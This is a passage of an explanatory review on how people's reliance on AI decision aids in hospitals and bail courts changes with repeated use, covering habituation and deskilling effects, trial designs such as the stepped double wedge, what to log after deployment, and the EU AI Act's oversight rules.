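$$\underbrace{Y(1,1)-Y(0,0)}_{\text{global}} = \underbrace{Y(0,1)-Y(0,0)}_{\text{immediate}} + \underbrace{Y(1,1)-Y(0,1)}_{\text{habituation}}$$

In the example, the benefit falls from 8 points for a new user to 4 points by case 100. Researchers who reported only the 4 points would miss this decline.

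The split comes from *Minimax designs for causal effects in temporal experiments with treatment habituation* (Basse, Ding and Toulis, 2019). In one of its examples, Allcott and Rogers (2014) mailed American households a monthly report on their energy use. Households used less energy after the first report, but the effect shrank sharply after a few more reports.

Measuring any of the four effects requires an outcome that researchers can observe in every case, whatever the decision. The child-protection trial used hospital records. Measuring such an outcome is much harder in bail hearings, because researchers can see whether defendants miss court or reoffend on bail only if the judge releases them.

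### Lost skill, missed practice and missing tools

The skilling effect is not part of the sum, and it cannot be calculated from the other three effects, because none of them involves people who have lost the advice. For example, *What Human-AI Interaction Leaves Behind* (Herrera-Poyatos, Peláez-González et al., 2026) reanalyses a classroom experiment in which an AI tutor substantially improved students' results in maths practice but produced no detectable gain in a later exam taken without it.

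Herrera-Poyatos and colleagues stress that a drop in performance when the AI is withdrawn is not enough to show deskilling. In the example, withdrawing the advice lowers accuracy from 74% to 66%. People who never had the advice score 70%, so 4 of the 8 points lost come from no longer having a useful tool, and only the other 4 are deskilling.

Those 4 points don't necessarily mean that anyone got worse. Perhaps everyone would have made 66% of decisions correctly without help at the start, and the people without AI then improved to 70% through practice while the people with AI stayed at 66%. The skilling effect would still be −4, but the cause would be missed practice, which matters most for trainees.

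The skilling effect also describes only the first case after the AI is withdrawn. A doctor who is out of practice might recover soon, or never. Pedersen and colleagues, who studied colonoscopy in Norway, suggest that deskilling may be temporary, but a hospital would have to keep measuring after the AI was gone to find out.

Opposite changes can also cancel out in an average. Vicente and colleagues (2025) trained 86 medical students with or without a simulated AI that was systematically wrong about one kind of difficult case. When the students later worked alone, those who had used the AI did slightly better on cases where it had been right, but repeated its error on others. Cabitza and Vicente (2026) tested 289 medical students on 30 cases whose correct answer was always "positive". Herrera-Poyatos and colleagues point out that a student could do well on these by recognising the disease,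 or just by becoming more inclined to answer "positive". A test of unaided skill therefore needs cases both with and without the disease.

### Six patterns and what to do about them

If none of the effects is zero, the immediate, habituation and global effects can have six combinations of signs, because the global effect must have the same sign as the other two when they agree. Wang and Baiocchi discuss remedies for the four combinations in which the immediate and habituation effects have opposite signs. The first and last rows, where those two effects have the same sign, list the obvious responses.

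| Immediate | Habituation | Global | Meaning | Possible response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| + | + | + | Helps at once, and more with use | Adopt the tool |
| + | − | + | Helps less with use, but still helps | Refresher training, or advice on selected cases |
| + | − | − | Helps at first, but now does harm | The same, with live use suspended until it works |
| − | + | + | Harms at first, but now helps | Training before live use, or a simpler interface |
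| − | + | − | Harms less with use, but still harms | Longer training or a redesign before any live use |
| − | − | − | Harms at once, and more with use | Withdraw the tool |

Evaluators who relied on a short trial would make the wrong decision about the tools in the third and fourth rows. They would approve one that does harm in the long run and reject one that people only need time to learn. Wang and Baiocchi call this learning time a "burn-in" period, and suggest that people go through it in realistic training sessions. For example, radiologists could practise on old scans with known diagnoses. They would learn faster than at work because they would find out at once whether the software was right, and their early mistakes would not harm patients.

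A pattern seen after a given number of cases may change with further use. A tool in the fifth row at case 50 might move to the fourth by case 200, or might never do so. Whether to keep training people depends on how fast the harm is shrinking.

The least predictable of these remedies is to give advice only on cases where people are likely to find it useful, so that they don't tire of it or follow it without thinking. Someone who gets advice on one case in five has a different history from all four groups in the example, so none of the four effects shows how she would respond. She might read each recommendation more carefully, or she might ignore it, as Raji and Liu's judge ignores a score she rarely sees. A hospital would have to test the selective version separately.

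The signs can also be wrong if the estimates are imprecise. If the estimated habituation effect is −1 point and the margin of error is 4 points either way, the hospital doesn't know which row it is in. It also can't conclude that habituation is absent unless the estimate is precise enough to rule out any effect large enough to matter.

### Over-reliance or inattention

When a benefit of AI advice shrinks with use, people may have started to follow the advice too readily or to ignore it. These two problems need nearly opposite remedies, but the four effects can be the same in both cases.

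To see why, suppose that people without advice are right in 70 of 100 cases and the AI is right in 74. The person and the AI disagree in 30 cases, and the AI is right in 17 of these and the person in 13. Suppose also that exposure does not change how well people judge cases on their own. The table shows how many decisions people change because of the advice.

| | Changed from wrong to right (of 17) | Changed from right to wrong (of 13) | All changes | Correct decisions (of 100) |
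|---|---|---|---|---|
| Advice for the first time | 12 | 4 | 16 | 78 |
| After exposure, following everything | 17 | 13 | 30 | 74 |
| After exposure, mostly ignoring the AI | 6 | 2 | 8 | 74 |

Accuracy falls from 78% to 74% whether people come to follow every recommendation or mostly ignore the AI, but they change nearly twice as many decisions as first-time users in the first case and half as many in the second. Researchers can estimate the number of changed decisions if they record the AI's recommendation in every case, even when nobody sees it. In this example, people without advice would agree with the hidden recommendation in 70 of 100 cases. First-time users would agree in 86, so the advice changes 16 decisions. It changes 30 for people who follow everything, who would agree in all 100, and 8 for people who mostly ignore the AI, who would agree in 78.

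Wang and Baiocchi call these changes "yielding", and divide the effect on outcomes by the share of decisions that change. First-time users gain 8 correct decisions from 16 changes, or 0.5 per change. People who ignore most of the advice also gain 0.5 per change but make fewer changes, while people who follow all of it gain 4 from 30, or 0.13 per change. The method assumes that nobody who would have agreed with the AI without seeing its advice decides differently after seeing it. A doctor who deliberately disagrees with the software would violate this assumption.

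More reliance is harmful only if the additional changes are mostly mistakes. In this example, when people go from 16 changes to 30, they correct 5 more errors and make 9 new ones. If the AI had been right in most of those 14 cases, blind trust would have raised accuracy. In Wang and Baiocchi's simple model of growing automation bias, people make better decisions as they defer more, provided the AI is right more than half the time. So people may not be using the advice wisely even when its benefit grows.

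The benefit may also shrink because people's own judgement gets worse. In the original example, accuracy in case 100 is 4 points lower after long exposure both with advice (74% against 78%) and without it (66% against 70%). People might therefore be using the advice as they did at first, but have become worse at the task. In that case, regular practice without the AI might help, but warnings about over-reliance and better alerts would not.

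Even good records of who changed which decision don't show why. A nurse may ignore an alert because it annoys her, because she has learned that it is wrong about patients like this one, or because she has no time. Wang and Baiocchi recommend follow-up interviews. Logs of how long people look at the advice could also help.

It is also risky to judge a single change of decision by how the case turned out. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* warns that counting "incorrect switches" this way ignores how little the decision-maker could know at the time. Suppose a judge planned to detain a man, saw that his predicted risk of arrest was only 10%, and released him. If police then arrest him, her change of mind looks like over-reliance, although it may have been reasonable. The outcomes of a hundred similar cases in which she made the same change would be much better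 evidence about her judgement.

### Changes that would have happened anyway

Suppose the advice in the original example raised accuracy by 12 points in case 1, and by only 4 in case 100. Habituation need not explain the whole fall. In case 1, nobody has any earlier exposure, so the habituation effect is zero and the global effect equals the immediate one. The change in the global effect between the two cases is therefore

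$$\tau_{100}-\tau_1 = (\delta_{100}-\delta_1)+\Delta_{100}$$

or, with the invented numbers, 4 − 12 = (8 − 12) − 4. Of the 8 points lost, 4 come from habituation. The other 4 were lost even for people who had never used the AI, so they must have another cause. Perhaps the hospital now gets patients who are easier to diagnose, which leaves less for the AI to improve. Doctors may also have gained experience, or a shortage of beds may limit what they can do with good advice. In a court, police may have begun to issue citations for minor offences, so that judges see different defendants.

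Comparing long-term users with people who first get advice in case 100 can separate the effect of past exposure to advice from other causes. Both groups have made 99 decisions and face the same patients and shortages, so if they are otherwise alike, they differ only in past exposure. Comparing long-term users with their own first month would mix the effect of exposure with those of experience and of changes in patients and shortages.

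Software companies face a similar problem when they test new features. Users may try a feature because it is new and then lose interest, or use it more as they get used to it. In *Novelty and Primacy*, Sadeghi, Gupta and colleagues (2021) estimate these effects in experiments at Microsoft with a difference-in-differences method, which compares how much two groups change over the same period.

Separating the immediate effect from the habituation effect also matters for predictions. Basse and colleagues recommend checking that the immediate effect is stable before projecting the habituation effect forward. If the immediate effect has dropped from 12 points to 8 because of new patients, a forecast for next year depends on who next year's patients will be, which we can't learn by studying habituation.

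### Where the assumptions fail

Wang and Baiocchi allow for carryover between one person's cases but not between people. In a hospital, a doctor who officially gets the software for the first time in case 100 may already have heard from colleagues which of its warnings to ignore. She would then behave partly like a long-term user, and the habituation effect would look smaller than it is. Doctors also share resources. If those with an alert system send more patients to intensive care, the others may find no free bed, so their patients do worse. This makes the alerts look better than they would if every doctor had them and competed for the same beds. Researchers can reduce both problems by assigning whole hospitals or departments that have little contact with one another, rather than individual doctors.

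People's behaviour must also not depend on whether they will receive advice later. Basse and colleagues note that it can if people know the schedule. A radiologist who knows that her software will be withdrawn next week might practise working without it beforehand, and the skilling effect would then understate the harm of a sudden failure.

Another assumption is that advice affects the outcome only through the decision. Imai and colleagues consider this plausible for bail, since a defendant is unlikely to know or care whether the judge saw a score. But they count only bail as the decision, and a score could also lead the judge to order monitoring, which might prevent a missed court date. In medicine, an alert could prompt a nurse to check on a patient more often even if the doctor's treatment decision did not change. Comparing patients' outcomes would still be fair, but some of the benefit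 would not come from better treatment decisions, so dividing it by the number of changed decisions would be misleading.

Finally, the AI has to stay the same. If a vendor updates an image reader halfway through a trial, long-term users have habits from the old version that first-time users lack. The habituation effect then partly reflects the difficulty of unlearning those habits.

Language models are a harder case because the user helps to produce the advice. They answer in free text that depends on the prompt, and some adapt to the user. A doctor who has used one for a hundred patients may write better questions and get better answers than a colleague using it for the first time. The habituation effect would include changes in both the doctor and the advice. Researchers also couldn't easily record what the model would have recommended to a doctor who never used it, because she wrote no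 prompt. Wang and Baiocchi leave it to future work to define effects for people and AI systems that adapt to each other.

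## Which trial designs recover these effects and which mislead

A trial can measure the four effects only if it includes people with the right histories of receiving advice. If researchers toss a coin to decide whether each case comes with advice, hardly anyone will have such a history. The chance that a person gets advice on all of the first ten cases is about one in a thousand, and by case 100 nearly everyone has had advice on roughly half the cases.

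In the invented figures for case 100, people with no earlier exposure were right 70% of the time without advice and 78% with it, while people with full exposure were right 66% of the time without it and 74% with it. If accuracy falls steadily with exposure, people who have had advice on half of their cases are right 68% of the time without it and 76% with it. A trial that randomises cases would show a benefit of 8 points, twice the global effect of 4, because lost skill lowers both figures equally.

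If researchers instead assign each person to get advice always or never, they compare 74% with 70% and find the right global effect. But they can't tell that the benefit is larger for people new to the advice, because nobody in the trial gets it for the first time on case 100. They also need more people, because randomising doctors may by chance put more of the good ones in one group. When cases are randomised instead, a good doctor's skill raises the results both with and without advice.

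In a crossover trial, each person works for a while with the AI and for a while without it, in random order. The first half fairly compares always having the AI with never having it. Just after the switch, one group is getting advice for the first time and the other has just lost it, so the example would give 78% against 66%, a difference of 12 points. Averaging the two halves combines a correct estimate with one that is three times too large.

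### Three ways a judge might respond to partial use

The errors can also go in the other direction. Raji and Liu work out the direction of the error for three simple models of a judge. Each model describes her responsiveness, the chance that she switches to the tool's recommendation when it differs from her own decision. Her responsiveness starts at a baseline *b* and changes with what she has seen so far, by an amount that depends on a number *a*.

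- **Exposure:** she responds more the larger the share of her past cases that came with a score, for the sake of consistency.
- **Limited capacity:** she responds less the larger the share of her past cases in which she saw a high-risk score.
- **Low trust:** she responds less the larger the share of her past cases in which she saw a score that turned out wrong.

Suppose two identical judges each hear half of a court's cases. The court can show both judges the score in a random half of their cases, or show it to one judge in every case and to the other in none. Raji and Liu compare the estimated effect on decisions under the two plans. They write *ρ* for the average difference between the recommended decision and the one the judge would make alone. If judges alone would detain 30% of defendants and the tool recommends detaining 50%, *ρ* is 0.2.

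Let *b* be 0.3 and *a* be 0.4 in the exposure model. A judge who sees the score in half of her cases has a responsiveness of 0.3 + 0.4 × 0.5, or 0.5, so the score raises her detention rate by 0.5 × 0.2, or 0.10. A judge who always sees it has a responsiveness of 0.7, and her detention rate rises by 0.14. The trial that randomises cases therefore understates the effect of full deployment by 0.04. In general, the shortfall is

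$$\frac{a\,\rho}{2}$$

The 2 comes from showing the score in half of the cases. If a court showed it in nine out of ten cases, the shortfall would be only a tenth of *aρ*, or 0.008, but there would be few cases without the score for comparison.

When the judge's capacity is limited, the error reverses sign and the trial overstates how responsive she will be after full deployment. She gets only half as many warnings during the trial, so she still has room to act on them. Low trust has the same effect because she sees only half of the tool's mistakes. In the table, *a*, *b* and *ρ* are as before, half of all scores are high-risk, and a quarter are wrong.

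| Model | Estimate when cases are randomised | Effect of full deployment |
|---|---|---|
| Exposure | 0.10 | 0.14 |
| Limited capacity | 0.04 | 0.02 |
| Low trust | 0.05 | 0.04 |

The low-trust model applies only if the judge learns how each case turned out before she hears the next one. Raji and Liu acknowledge that this isn't true for bail, but think it may be approximately true for some medical diagnoses. They also note that the three tendencies can act together. A court would then have to know their relative strengths to tell whether its trial's result was too optimistic or too pessimistic, and a single trial that provides advice in half of the cases can't reveal those strengths.

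*ρ* is also easy to misread because it is a net figure. If the tool is stricter than the judge in 20 cases out of 100 and more lenient in another 20, *ρ* is zero. The models then predict no bias in the average detention rate, even though full deployment might change many more individual decisions than the trial did.

### A simulation with the Dane County cases

Raji and Liu tried their models on the cases from the Dane County trial. Since that trial had only one judge, they invented more judges and divided the cases among them. They assumed that each simulated judge, deciding alone, would have made the same decision as the real judge. They did this even for cases where the real judge had seen the score, because nobody knows what the judge would have decided without it. The simulated judges then switched to the tool's recommendation as often as each model implied.

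Under the exposure model, the estimated effect was largest when one simulated judge got all the scores and the other got none. How the scores were distributed could change the estimate by a factor of up to ten for non-white women, but made little difference for white men. The original trial found effects close to zero, so even a tenfold change may be small in absolute terms. Changes in the rate of correct decisions were typically about a tenth as large as changes in the decisions themselves.

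The simulation also varied the score at which the tool recommends cash bail. The paper's main text reports smaller effects with a lower cut-off, but its appendix reports larger ones. Effects could shrink because a lower cut-off produces more warnings, which makes a judge with limited capacity less responsive, or grow because it produces more recommendations that are stricter than her own decisions. Either way, a trial with one cut-off may be a poor guide to the same tool with another.

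These simulations are not evidence that real judges behave as the models assume, because the simulated judges were programmed to behave that way. Raji and Liu do offer one piece of evidence about the real judge in the Dane County cases. The cases were spread over 274 days, and the share with a score varied by chance from day to day. On days with a higher share, the judge agreed with the tool more often in cases with a score (a correlation of 0.26) and less often in cases without one (−0.18). This fits the exposure model, though Raji and Liu call it far from conclusive.

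These correlations may be an artifact of how daily agreement was calculated. The judge's average daily agreement was 70.1% in cases with a score and 65.9% in cases without one, but 71.2% in all cases together, which is higher than either. This could happen if days without any cases of one kind were counted as zero agreement for that kind. Such days would by themselves produce a positive correlation for cases with a score and a negative one for cases without. The trial's data are public, so anyone can check this.

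### When the outcome is a correct decision

A larger effect on a judge's decisions isn't necessarily a better one, so Wang and Baiocchi build similar models in which the outcome is whether the decision is correct. They calculate the bias of a trial that randomises cases, which is its average estimate minus the true global effect. In the formulas, *p* is the share of cases with advice, *μ* is the share of recommendations that are right, and *β* is the strength of carryover, or how far past experience can shift the chance that the person agrees with the AI. The biases below are for a very long trial with *p* = 0.5, *μ* = 0.8 and *β* = 0.2 (−0.2 for alert fatigue).

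| What develops with exposure | Long-run bias | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Automation bias | −(1 − *p*)(2*μ* − 1)*β* | −0.06 |
| Alert fatigue | −(1 − *p*)(2*μ* − 1)(1 − *μ*)*β* | +0.012 |
| Calibrated reliance | −(1 − *p*)*β* | −0.10 |

In the automation-bias model, a person who always gets advice comes to agree with the AI 20 percentage points more often than a first-time user. In 100 cases, that means 16 more agreements with right recommendations and 4 more with wrong ones, so accuracy rises by 12 points. People in the trial have half as much exposure and gain only 6 points. The trial therefore understates the tool's benefit after full deployment by 6 points.

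With alert fatigue, people respond less to the AI's advice as they see more mistakes. A fifth of the recommendations are wrong, so full exposure lowers agreement by a fifth of 20 points, or 4 points, and accuracy by 2.4 points. The trial includes only half of this decline, so it overstates the tool's benefit by 1.2 points. The bias is greatest when the AI is right 75% of the time, because a nearly perfect AI causes little fatigue and ignoring an AI that is right half the time does not lower accuracy.

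Someone who develops calibrated reliance agrees with the AI more often when it is right and less often when it is wrong. Both changes improve decisions, so all 20 points of carryover become gains in accuracy, however good the AI is. The trial includes only 10 of those points. This is the largest of the three errors, and it understates the benefit of the tools that people learn to use well.

The first two signs depend on the strong assumption that people are as likely to agree with the AI when it is wrong as when it is right. In practice, a competent doctor agrees with it more often when it is right, so the AI may be much less reliable in the cases where she disagrees, which are the only ones where she can learn to defer. Suppose it is right in only 40% of the additional cases in which she defers. Her 20 additional agreements then consist of 8 improvements and 12 mistakes, and full exposure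 lowers her accuracy by 4 points. The trial would show only half of that loss and make the tool look too good. The sign for automation bias therefore depends on how often the AI is right when it and the doctor disagree. A trial can measure this by recording the AI's hidden recommendation in the cases where the doctor gets no advice.

Short trials have less of this bias, but they average over cases in which people were still new to the AI, and a hospital wants to know how its doctors will do once they are used to it. If the influence of each past case fades by a tenth with every new one, the average estimate in the automation-bias example is too low by about 2 points after 10 cases and 5 points after 100. But the 10-case estimate is also about 5 points below the effect on the last case, because it includes the early cases. Even if the trial randomised people, it would fall about 3 points short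 of that effect if it reported only the average. Reporting the last cases separately easily fixes the error from averaging.

### Staggering the starts and the stops

Wang and Baiocchi propose a "stepped double wedge" trial to measure all four effects. Some people always get advice, some never do, some start at different times and some stop at different times. Here is a version with four periods, where 1 means advice and 0 means none. The last column shows roughly how their formula would divide 100 people.

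| Group | Period 1 | Period 2 | Period 3 | Period 4 | People |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always advised | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 15 |
| Stops in period 4 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 10 |
| Stops in period 3 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 9 |
| Stops in period 2 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 8 |
| Starts in period 2 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 12 |
| Starts in period 3 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 13 |
| Starts in period 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 15 |
| Never advised | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 18 |

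In period 3, the people who have had advice throughout are the "always" group and those who will stop getting it in period 4. The people who have never had advice are the "never" group and those who will start getting it in period 4.

| Effect in period 3 | Compare | With |
|---|---|---|
| Global | Advised throughout | Never advised so far |
| Immediate | Starting in period 3 | Never advised so far |
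| Habituation | Advised throughout | Starting in period 3 |
| Skilling | Stopping in period 3 | Never advised so far |

The never-advised group is the largest because three of the four comparisons use it. Wang and Baiocchi choose the group sizes that minimize the worst-case total error across the four effects (a "minimax" design).

In their version, each period is a single case, so a trial with 28 cases per person, the median in their review, would have 56 groups. Hospitals would more likely use weeks or months, but people can learn a lot in the first week, so the estimate of the immediate effect would include some early learning. The hospital's software also has to store each doctor's schedule and track where she is in it. Trials that randomise patients can use a simpler rule, such as whether a patient's record number is odd or even.

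Most of the design predates its application to AI advice. In *Focusing on the Long-term*, Hohnhold, O'Brien and Tang (2015) studied how people's responses to online advertisements change as they see more of them. According to Wang and Baiocchi, they used two designs. The first started groups on the new version at different times and kept them on it, much like the staggered starts above. The second gave the new version to a different group in each period, for that period only. In a hospital, a few different doctors might try the software each week while their colleagues use it all the time.

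Basse and colleagues (*Biometrika*, 2023) worked out the minimax group sizes for staggered starts, with cases in mind such as a promotional campaign whose recipients gradually start to ignore the mail. Their method relies on random assignment and does not require a model of how quickly people get used to something, which matters here because nobody knows which of the three models above, if any, describes real judges and doctors. Wang and Baiocchi added staggered stops and the "always" and "never" groups, which make it possible to estimate the skilling and global effects as well.

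### What the additional information costs

The double wedge estimates the global effect less precisely than a trial with only the "always" and "never" groups. In period 4 of the example, only those two groups, about 33 people out of 100, still contribute to the estimate, whereas the two-group trial would use everyone. The double wedge also compares different people with one another, so it loses the advantage of comparing each doctor with herself.

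Wang and Baiocchi used simulations to find when the double wedge estimates the global effect better than a trial that randomises cases. They measured total error, which combines bias with chance variation. The table shows how many decision-makers the double wedge needs to have the lower total error.

| Strength of carryover | Automation bias | Alert fatigue | Calibrated reliance |
|---|---|---|---|
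| 0.05 | About 3,678 | Never ahead | About 1,247 |
| 0.1 | About 833 | Never ahead | About 260 |
| 0.2 | About 175 | About 5,827 | Always ahead |

"Never" and "always" apply only to the numbers they simulated, and all the figures depend on other settings, such as how much people differ and how many cases each decides. The median trial that randomised cases had about 28 decision-makers, far too few for the double wedge to be more accurate than randomising cases, except when people quickly learn to tell good advice from bad. With weak carryover or alert fatigue, randomising cases gives a biased answer, but it is usually closer to the truth than the double wedge's.

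Total error is not the only consideration when choosing a design. A larger trial reduces chance variation but not bias, so a big trial that randomises cases can produce a narrow confidence interval around the wrong number. The double wedge is imprecise, but its wide confidence interval reflects that. If a hospital mainly wants to know whether its doctors are losing skill, a trial that randomises cases can't show this without further assumptions about how people behave, even if its total error for the global effect is small.

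### What a court with a few judges can do

Wang and Baiocchi suggest that trials with few decision-makers consider assigning each person either to always get advice or to never get it. This is sensible with 40 radiologists but not much help with four judges, because judges differ so widely in how strict they are that comparing two with two would mostly measure which judges were in each group.

A small court could randomise which cases come with a score and also vary the share that do. Raji and Liu call for more designs of this general kind, which randomise both between and within decision-makers. Suppose a judge sees the score in 25% of her cases for several months, then in 75% for several more. With the numbers from the exposure example, the estimated effect on detention would be 0.08 in the first phase and 0.12 in the second. Extending a straight line through these two estimates to 100%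 gives 0.14, which is the true effect when she sees the score in every case.

The line would be very uncertain. With 1,000 hearings in each phase, the margin of error on the 0.14 would be about ±0.11. The line could also be wrong, for example if the judge starts to take the score seriously only once she sees it nearly every time. If the low-share phase always comes first, a change in local politics could look like an effect of exposure, so several courts should run the phases in different orders.

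The court can at least set an upper limit on the effect of full deployment. It can estimate *ρ* by comparing the judge's decisions with the hidden recommendations in the hearings without a score. If *ρ* is 0.2, and she responds equally to strict and lenient recommendations, full deployment can't raise detention by more than 20 points. If the measured effect is 10 points, the effect of full deployment could then be up to twice as large. This range is wide, but it is more informative than reporting 10 points as the effect of adopting the tool.

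A state that plans to introduce a score everywhere could also have counties start in random order over a year or two, rather than all on one day as Kentucky did with its bail law. No county would have to give up the score, and while some were still waiting, researchers could compare new users, experienced users and non-users at the same time. Because counties would be the units randomized, a dozen of them would give only rough estimates, but those estimates would capture how the score's effect changes as judges gain experience with it.

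A good test may detect a change in skill with only a few people. A hospital with six radiologists could have each of them read old scans with known diagnoses, without AI, before the software arrives and every six months afterwards, using the same kind of scans each time. If their scores fell, the hospital would know that skill had declined and could schedule practice without the AI, although it couldn't be sure that the software was the cause without a comparison group.

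### What to record after deployment

Most trials end after a few dozen decisions per person, so slow changes in reliance will usually appear only after a tool is in regular use. Ordinary records are of little use for finding these changes unless they log, for every case, who saw which advice and how much of the tool's advice that person had already seen.

| Item | What it helps to find out |
|---|---|
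| The recommendation, even when nobody sees it | How often people would agree with the AI anyway |
| The decision-maker and the number of recommendations seen so far | Whether behaviour changes with exposure or with the calendar |
| Whether and for how long the person opened the advice | Whether people have stopped reading it |
| The decision, and the person's first opinion if the workflow asks for one | Reliance as opposed to agreement |
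| The outcome, and whether the decision kept it hidden | Whether people follow the AI more when it is right |
| The version of the tool | Whether an update changed the advice |
| The number of cases that day | Whether a change is due to workload |

A hospital-wide average can hide rising agreement with the AI among long-term users. Suppose these users make 60% of decisions and agree with the AI 80% of the time, while new staff make the other 40% and agree 55% of the time. Overall agreement is then 70%. If it was also 70% at the start, monthly reports would show no change, even though agreement among the long-term users may have risen by 10 points. Plotting agreement against the number of recommendations each person has seen would reveal the increase.

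A hospital might also withhold advice from a small random sample of cases, say 5%, to check whether the tool still helps. Doctors still get advice on nearly every case, so this avoids most of the bias from partial use. But it compares doctors who have the advice with doctors who have just lost it, so with the figures for case 100 it would show a benefit of 8 points instead of 4. If doctors lose skill, this check will make the tool look more and more valuable. The hospital needs a second comparison, such as a trial in which new doctors start using the tool at randomly chosen times during their first year, or the test on old scans.

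### What European law requires

The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, regulates "high-risk" AI systems. These include many medical devices that contain AI and tools that help judges research facts and apply the law to a case. A checklist like the Public Safety Assessment, which people can score by hand, may not count as AI under the Act, and the Act doesn't govern American courts anyway.

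Article 14, on human oversight, requires developers to design high-risk systems so that the people overseeing them can understand the system's limits, override its output and stay aware of automation bias, which the article names. Under Article 26, the hospital or court that uses the system must assign oversight to people with suitable competence, training and authority. It must also monitor how the system works and keep the system's logs for at least six months. Article 72, on post-market monitoring, requires developers to collect and analyse data on a system's performance for as long as it is in use, including data from the organisations that use it.

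These duties were due to start in August 2026 for high-risk uses such as those in courts, and in August 2027 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. An amending law that entered into force on 27 July 2026 postponed the first date to 2 December 2027 and the second to 2 August 2028, according to *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (The National Law Review, 2026). Many tools already in use by those dates get more time.

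Neither the oversight rules nor the monitoring rules explicitly require anyone to measure how people's reliance changes with use. A developer could meet Article 14 with some training and a warning about automation bias in the manual, though nothing in the evidence on repeated use suggests that awareness alone keeps reliance from changing. For most systems, the Act also doesn't specify that logs must include the person's decision. A hospital that deleted its logs after the required six months could not compare a radiologist's first hundred readings with her readings three years later, and in many cases the logs would be gone before anyone knew whether the AI had missed a cancer.
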